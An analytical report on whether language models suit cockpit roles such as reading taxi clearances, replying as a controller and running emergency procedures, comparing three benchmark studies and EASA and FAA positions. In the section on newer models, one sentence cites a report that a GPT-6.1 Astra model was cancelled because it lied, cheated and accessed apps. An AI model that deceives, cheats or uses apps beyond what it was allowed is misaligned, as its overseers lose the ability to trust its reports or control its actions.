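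The fallback would also have to change from leaving the display blank to stopping a moving aircraft, and the crew would then have to work out where it was and what the controller had said. The designers should keep the stops before runways in separate conventional software, because without those stops a wrong route could take the aircraft onto an active runway. Such a failure could be catastrophic, and EASA does not currently accept learned components in functions that critical.

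### How well the models performed

The three studies tested different parts of the problem.

| Study | Task | Sample | Best result | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Identify the action and details in ground-control messages | 1,000 messages, 11 models | 42% fully correct (GPT-5.1) | Accurate written transcripts; no training for the task |
| Ghazanfari and colleagues | Reply to a pilot as the controller | One 36-turn flight, 9 models, 540 conversations | 2.9 out of 5 for correctness (GPT-5.4) | Pilot's messages fixed; no live traffic data |
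| Yuan and colleagues | Carry out emergency procedures | 73 tasks on two light aircraft, 12 models, 3 runs each | 73% of runs successful (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Simulated cockpit; no handbook procedures supplied |

Chang and colleagues used messages from Singapore's Changi Airport, so their test is the closest to the taxi example. GPT-5.1 got the action and every critical detail right in 42% of the messages, and the other ten models did so in between 9% and 26%. The leading models were good at callsigns, but several others identified fewer than a fifth of the runways correctly. GPT-5.1 averaged four seconds per message. Two Gemini models that did better on a more lenient score took about 15 seconds, which would be too slow for the five-second limit.

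GPT-4o mini got 16% of the written messages fully right, but none of those transcribed by any of five general-purpose speech recognisers. It was the only language model tested on speech. A system adapted to Changi's controllers and taxiway names might do much better, and the scoring may count some harmless labelling differences as errors. Even so, a crew that had to correct more than half of the routes would soon stop using the system.

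The controller experiment shows that fluency is a poor sign of correctness. On average, GPT-5.5 gave the models 4.1 out of 5 for handling callsigns but only 2.1 for giving the right instruction. The human expert rated correctness higher, at 3.8 on a sample where GPT-5.5 gave 2.9, but agreed that it was the models' weakest area. The models had no radar picture or current weather, so they often lacked information that a controller would have used.

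In the emergency tests, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 73% of runs, but it succeeded in all three attempts on only 53% of the tasks. If success had been equally likely on every task, that figure would have been about 38%. Its failures were therefore concentrated in certain tasks, which might help designers decide which tasks to exclude from its role. In most failed runs across the 12 models, the model achieved the essential result, such as restarting the engine, but didn't complete other required steps.

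Newer models have replaced many of those tested. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna in September. These supersede the GPT-5 models in all three studies. GPT-4o mini is older still, and Yuan and colleagues tested later versions of Gemini and Qwen than the other two teams. The scores probably understate what the best current models can do, but a manufacturer cannot assume that each new version is better. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 46% of the emergency runs, compared with 53% for its predecessor, GLM-5.1.

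### Is the general ability worth having?

The main argument for a general model is that it may handle situations its designers did not specify. For example, a controller might tell a crew to follow the aircraft ahead and turn left after the fire engines. Conventional software that relies on taxiway names would fail to process this instruction, but a language model might interpret it correctly. Ghazanfari and colleagues cite an experiment near airports without control towers, in which models combined radio calls, weather reports, aircraft tracks and charts to identify danger. The models scored above 0.85 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed dangers and false alarms.

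But the restrictions that make the taxi system safer also remove much of this advantage. The system has no field for fire engines, so the model should return "unclear". Designers could let the model add a written note for the crew, but the map check could not verify it. None of the three studies tested situations without an established procedure or a known correct answer, so they leave the main argument for general models largely untested.

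General knowledge can also conflict with a particular aircraft's procedures. After an electrical fire, one model left the standby battery off, contrary to the handbook, because the battery had been part of the fire procedure. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 40% of the time on 20 tasks where models tended to make plausible mistakes of this kind, and 80% of the time on 20 comparison tasks. Models with better overall scores improved much less on the error-prone tasks than on the comparison tasks. Giving the model the handbook would probably help, but a simple electronic checklist could also display the right procedure, and there would be much less to verify.

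Learning assurance also requires training data to be related to an operational design domain and test data to be kept separate from training data, both of which are difficult with a general model. Yuan and colleagues could not rule out that the models had already learned from the handbooks behind their tasks, because the handbooks are public and outsiders cannot fully inspect the training data, so a high score might partly reflect memory.

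A manufacturer could avoid that problem by freezing a model and testing it on clearances recorded afterwards. Because the role is narrow, the test would need fairly little recording. The 1,000 messages from Changi took about 1.2 hours of radio traffic, so 3,000 would take less than four. If the model made no errors on 3,000 independent messages, its error rate would be below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. That result would apply only to similar messages, and a few hours at one airport would include few rare instructions or unfamiliar accents. The manufacturer would also need a copy of the model that the supplier could not change. Models that anyone can download suit this better, but in the controller experiment they scored 1.7 for correctness, against 2.7 for those available only through their developers.

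### What regulators accept

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's Proposed Issue 03 would allow off-the-shelf models, including language models, under "strict criticality limits" and with careful evaluation of their performance. The summary does not give the limits, but they are unlikely to be looser than the existing ones for machine learning, because a manufacturer that buys a finished model has less evidence about how the supplier built it. The taxi display might fit within such limits as long as the crew confirm every route, but a system that moves the aircraft would be much less likely to.

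In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants, "What should the system not be used for?" Nobody could list every use to rule out for a general-purpose model. An applicant could give a much better answer by listing the few outputs that the surrounding software allows. The same paper includes language models among the emerging technologies for discussion at an EASA event that month, so the agency's approach to them is still developing.

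The FAA does not appear to have published specific conditions for language models in aircraft systems. *N 1370.52 Generative AI Tools and Services* sets an interim policy for the FAA's own employees and contractors and does not address certification. A frozen language model would presumably fall under the agency's general approach to learned AI.

Urban Air Mobility News reported that the policy statement the FAA planned for late 2024 would tell applicants to disclose their use of AI and discuss a certification path early. The policy would cover AI used to help prepare documents as well as AI in the aircraft. A manufacturer that used a language model to draft its safety assessment would therefore have to disclose that, even if the aircraft carried only conventional software.
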